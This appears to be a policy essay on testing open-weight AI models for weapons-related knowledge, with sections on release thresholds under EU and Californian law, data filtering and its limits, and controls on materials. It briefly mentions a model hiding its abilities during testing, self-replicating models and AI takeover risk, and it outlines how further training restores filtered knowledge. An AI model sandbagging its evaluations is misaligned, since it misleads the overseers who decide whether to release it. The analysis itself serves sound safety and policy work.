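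Before publishing weights, the developer should have to show that any improvement over earlier models is smaller than a limit set in advance. Failing to find an improvement isn't enough, because a small, careless study will usually find none. Suppose the limit is a win rate of 60 percent. If the new model wins 100 of 200 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval is 43 to 57 percent, and the developer can rule out a gain that large. If it wins 25 of 50, the win rate is the same but the interval is 36 to 64 percent, so the developer can't. There should also be a fixed limit on the number of usable procedures the model produces, because a model that is no worse than a dangerous predecessor is still dangerous.

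McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have contradicted their conclusions and whether they recorded these beforehand. They also ask how much time the evaluators had to interpret the results before release, and whether any disagreed. According to Gupta and colleagues, no developer's report had met all the criteria in the standard. A report could meet them all and still describe a poor test, since the standard covers only what developers disclose.

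### When to test people

If the new model's procedures are clearly better, the next step is a trial with people. Participants should be randomly assigned to three groups, which use the new model, the old model or web search alone to attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires the skill in which the model improved. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on problems solved at a desk, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial showed that written gains don't always carry over to practical work.

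Such trials are too slow and expensive to run for every new model. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable results. The difference between two models may also be much smaller than the difference between a model and a search engine. If 20 percent of people succeed with the old model and 35 percent with the new one, a trial needs about 140 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Researchers can test the written procedures first and run these trials only for models that appear to have made real progress.

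### Publishing results without publishing recipes

Without revealing how to make anything, a developer can publish the number and general type of tasks, the win rates with their intervals, the share of procedures with fatal errors and the level of agreement among the experts. It can also include a harmless sample question and answer.

Testers should not share the restricted tasks, the models' answers, or the experts' comments. The comments would show a malicious user which of a model's mistakes to correct. Detailed scores for narrow topics could also help such a user choose a model, so it is safer to publish scores only for broad categories.

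McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, any details that are too sensitive to publish, and including a statement from it in the public report. Jin and colleagues offer their code and redacted templates on request, but share the questions, full prompts and raw answers only with vetted researchers.

Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested because it refused so little that naming it might have helped someone looking for such a model. As a result, other researchers can't repeat the test or find out whether the model's successor is better. An independent institute that knew the name could test later models against it and publish only the size of the change.

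## Should small models be exempt from safety rules, and what protects once weights are public?

AI safety laws already exempt most small models from their strictest requirements, because lawmakers set the thresholds by training compute and, in some American states, by the developer's revenue. Exempting small models from the most expensive tests is reasonable for now, but exempting them from all testing for hazardous knowledge is harder to justify, because these models keep improving and nobody can recall them after release. Once the weights are public, having filtered hazardous material out of the training data still gives some protection, and controls on chemicals and DNA orders work regardless of which model a person has used.

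### How the rules leave small models out

The European Union's AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took at least 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication), it can generate language, images or video, and it can do a wide range of tasks competently, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The stricter level is for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test for serious risks, reduce them, and report serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as amended up to July 2026).

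A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training needs about four more to adjust the parameters. A model with 20 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × 20 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 operations

That is 18 times the lower threshold but less than a fifth of the higher one, 10^25 operations. To reach the higher threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens. The formula counts only the parameters a model uses at a time, so a model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters would need only 2.7 × 10^23 operations to train on the same text. The estimate also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled.

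The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the basic duties that would still apply to the 20-billion-parameter model. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights and some information about the design. An open-weight model with a more restrictive licence may not qualify. None of the four duties specifically requires developers to test whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

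The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the stricter group. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. But the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and a designated model must have equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. A small model could therefore exceed a fixed level of danger and still not qualify on capability because the leading models had advanced further. It might qualify on impact if enough people used it, but the concern would then be its wide use rather than what it can do.

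The 10^25 threshold may change. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it because tens of models would soon exceed it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would leave small models even further below it.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and outside evaluations, and Mondaq reports that recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The developer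 of a small open model could receive the second kind of request, but regulators would learn much less about the model's safety from a training-data summary than from a safety test.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets a higher compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. Its main duty, to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, applies only to developers above that threshold with annual revenue over $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The example model reaches less than 2 percent of California's threshold, so the plan would not have to cover it even if a company as large as Meta released it. SB 53 also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would usually not cover help with making an illegal drug, whatever the model's size.

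### Is the exemption justified?

Cost is the strongest practical argument for exempting small models, since a university team or start-up could not afford a large trial with human participants for every model. Small models also know fewer rare facts than large ones, so testing them less is a sensible way to save money. The exemption also protects legitimate uses, including research and work with private records.

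The economic benefits of open weights are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU economy and that open-source software contributes about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run. They found little direct evidence of such benefits from open-weight AI, and a model whose training data remain secret may not bring the same benefits as fully open software.

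In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, had used open models to investigate an attack on its servers after the safeguards on closed models blocked its work. Days after the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite was at least as likely.

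Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and several of the signatories publish open ones or sell the hardware to run them. The letter is also mainly an argument against banning open weights. A law could require developers to test a model's knowledge of biology before release without such a ban, so the letter does little to show that small models should go untested.

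A fixed compute threshold becomes less suitable as training methods improve, because developers can release increasingly capable models without crossing it. Small models have been catching up with earlier leading ones within about a year, so training with the same 1.8 × 10^24 operations produces a more capable model each year. The same accumulation problem arises when each developer compares its model only with the last one.

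Compute and revenue also don't measure how many people could misuse a model, and far more people can run a small model than a flagship. Once released, a start-up's weights are as hard to recall as Google's. Revenue doesn't show how much testing a model needs, though it is a fair guide to how much its developer can afford.

A written test could decide which small models need closer examination. Developers already run such tests, as Meta did for Code World Model. If a small model scored below a fixed level, the developer could publish it without further trials. If it scored higher, specialists could examine its full answers, including those from a copy that did not refuse. This would cost far less than a trial with people and would catch improvements that compute thresholds miss. Özcan and colleagues propose a broader system of this kind, in which how openly a model is released depends on evidence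 about its risks rather than on whether the developer favours open release.

### When would releasing the weights do more harm than good?

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered open-weight models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological weapons. He estimated that they would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if all such models were closed and had good safeguards. This figure covers all open models at that capability level, whereas his estimate of 2,000 deaths for gpt-oss-120b covered only that release.

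Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID-19 at about 30 million and guessed that open models at this level would raise the annual chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. The basic calculation is

0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000, the annual chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the pandemics would have to be deadlier. He said the number of reasonably competent people who want to cause a pandemic is very uncertain, and that publicity after a first attack could increase it.

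At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that publishing the weights, rather than offering the same models as hosted services, would bring economic benefits that large. He still thought that releasing models at this level would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep much more powerful AI under control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, so even a modest reduction in that risk could outweigh the deaths from pandemics.

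He thought open release probably becomes harmful on balance at a higher level, when models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half or can copy and sustain themselves without human help. He was less certain about models that help specialists develop new biological weapons, but expected the case for releasing those to be weaker too. He did not campaign for open release at the lower level. He also said that giving safety researchers better access to closed models would reduce the benefit of publishing weights.

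The conclusion depends heavily on the risk of an AI takeover. For someone who considers that risk very small, or expects governments and companies to handle it well, the remaining consideration is Greenblatt's judgement that the deaths outweigh the ordinary benefits. His estimate of deaths also depends on closed models having good safeguards. If hosted models would often answer the same requests, as ChatGPT did in the cases the Wall Street Journal reported, publishing weights adds fewer deaths than he calculated.

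One reader thought the estimate of 0.1 percent was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to kill many people and rarely use them, so few of them may want to maximise deaths. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk but found it hard to rule out moderately competent attempts. A third reader worried that a model could hide its abilities during testing, leading its developer to release it by mistake.

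In reply, one reader found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models. They mostly used models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, which are less capable and reach any given danger level later. If that is right, publishing only small models would preserve much of the benefit for safety research at a lower risk. Greenblatt was unsure about this and expected large models to become more useful to researchers as the software for studying them improved. The reader's observation is a reason to treat small models more leniently, but only until they reach the danger level themselves.

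The same reader suggested that a developer would lose little business by leaving biology out of a small model's training data, because customers who need biology usually choose a larger model anyway. Greenblatt thought that any company releasing an open model that could help amateurs with biological weapons should at least filter virology out of its training data.

### Can developers leave the dangerous knowledge out?

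Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights, and people who alter a model can use it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could be kept from learning that knowledge in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered text and the others on text with most of the documents relevant to biological threats removed.

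The filter had two stages. First, software searched each document for words common in a collection of 24,453 biology papers. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small language model then classified the rest as either hazardous biology or something harmless, such as ordinary medicine. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set.

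The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering large datasets can be expensive and can reduce their quality. In this experiment, the second stage used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of general knowledge on standard tests. But those tests may miss subtler effects, and the researchers deliberately kept the models modest, training the unfiltered one only until it answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

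They also found a weakness in WMDP that affects how to read small models' scores. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, far above chance. A model that scores 55 percent may therefore know much less than the usual correction for guessing suggests. To avoid this, they used 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the models never saw the choices side by side, where the filtered models scored no better than chance.

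In the main test, the researchers trained each finished model further on 305 million tokens of biology text, as someone trying to restore the knowledge might. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge in a finished model, had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, while filtering remained effective for 10,000. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid the earlier methods but did not affect the filtered models.

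This resistance is large compared with that of other methods but small in absolute terms. The further training took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that continuing for longer would cost little. They argue that collecting good training text would be harder, since even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to make. This is a reasonable obstacle for an amateur but a weaker one for a trained biologist who already knows the literature.

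EU rules are unlikely to cover people who restore such knowledge. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, training on another 305 million would add about 0.002 percent to that compute. The threshold sensibly spares businesses that make small adjustments, but it also makes the developer's choices before release matter far more than any duty on people who later modify the model.

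### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each summary with its question. They did worse after the addition of circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. However, no combination of defences withstood further training together with the supplied text.

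In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that such a model would add little because its user could have read the same documents. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) now thinks that the paper may have been too optimistic and that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models. He can write software himself, for example, yet AI agents that run his experiments still help him enormously. A specialist could likewise give papers to a filtered model and benefit from its analysis. This matters more as small models get better at reasoning and using search.

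One reader of O'Brien's posts also objected that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics, and that a developer could prevent this only by weakening the model's other abilities. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to test this properly. The problem could be worse for explosives and drugs than for biological weapons, because much of the relevant chemistry is ordinary chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* tested only biology, so it offers no evidence that a filter would work for a drug recipe.

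Filtering also seems to remove knowledge more reliably than it prevents harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that another team's models, trained on data cleaned of toxic text, did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. Also teaching models false biology had no clear benefit and often raised their scores on the hazardous questions.

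OpenAI may have seen no effect from its filtering of gpt-oss because it left too much biology material in. A model may still learn a fact that appears in its training data 500 times instead of 1,000. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all the hazardous text, even if that meant losing some harmless documents. The two projects differed in many other ways, so this is only a likely explanation.

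Researchers are trying to reduce the loss of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual words or parts of words, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents and removing the whole document wastes good material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to certain parameters during training, so that the developer can erase them afterwards. In a test with Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge. A developer would still need to show that the knowledge stayed out after determined retraining.

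Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with repeated steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone. The experiment used ordinary medical literature, so nobody yet knows whether the result holds for weapons knowledge in larger models. If it does, an attacker would need far more suitable text, which may be harder to get than computing power.

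Filtering may also work less well in smaller models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show what happens at 8 or 30 billion. Distillation could also undermine filtering in a small model. If the larger model it is distilled from contains knowledge of hazardous biology, that model's outputs could pass some of it on, so the developer would have to filter those outputs as well.

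Even when filtering a model's training data works, the model can be more dangerous than its predecessor, as a recent commercial case shows. In October 2026 Moonshot said that it had removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model of about 3 trillion parameters. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own hacking test, which was lower than the 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions but higher than its predecessor's score. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, and they concern hacking rather than weapons or drugs, but any developer that reports a filter's effect should also compare the filtered model with its previous release.

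### Protection outside the model

Hosting sites are the obvious place to limit the spread of altered copies. A law could require hosts to remove copies that their makers advertise as answering dangerous requests, and to act quickly when a government institute reports a hazardous model. This would mainly affect casual users, and it could hinder researchers who need such copies for testing. Hosts could give approved researchers access, though checking applicants would take money and staff.

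Controls on materials apply even when the model runs offline. Alongside the international treaties, EU law limits public sales of certain explosives precursors and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. A seller's report may be the first warning police get about someone who runs a model on a private computer. These controls are weaker for drugs because of the illicit trade in chemicals. They also burden honest buyers such as farmers and small laboratories.

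Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent biological weapons by comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking the customer's identity. Many already do this voluntarily. Greenblatt argued that much better screening would reduce the risk from open-weight models, and that companies releasing very capable ones should publicly support it. Screening cannot stop someone who already has a dangerous agent, and it does not address explosives or drugs.

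A control of this kind doesn't have to be perfect to offset a modest gain from a model. If the central estimate of 1.42 from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial applied to a whole project, and a control on materials stopped 30 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the combined effect would be

1.42 × 0.70 ≈ 0.99

which would leave the overall chance of success almost unchanged. The trial itself did not include such a barrier. A model that tripled the chance of success would require a control that stopped two-thirds of those attempts.
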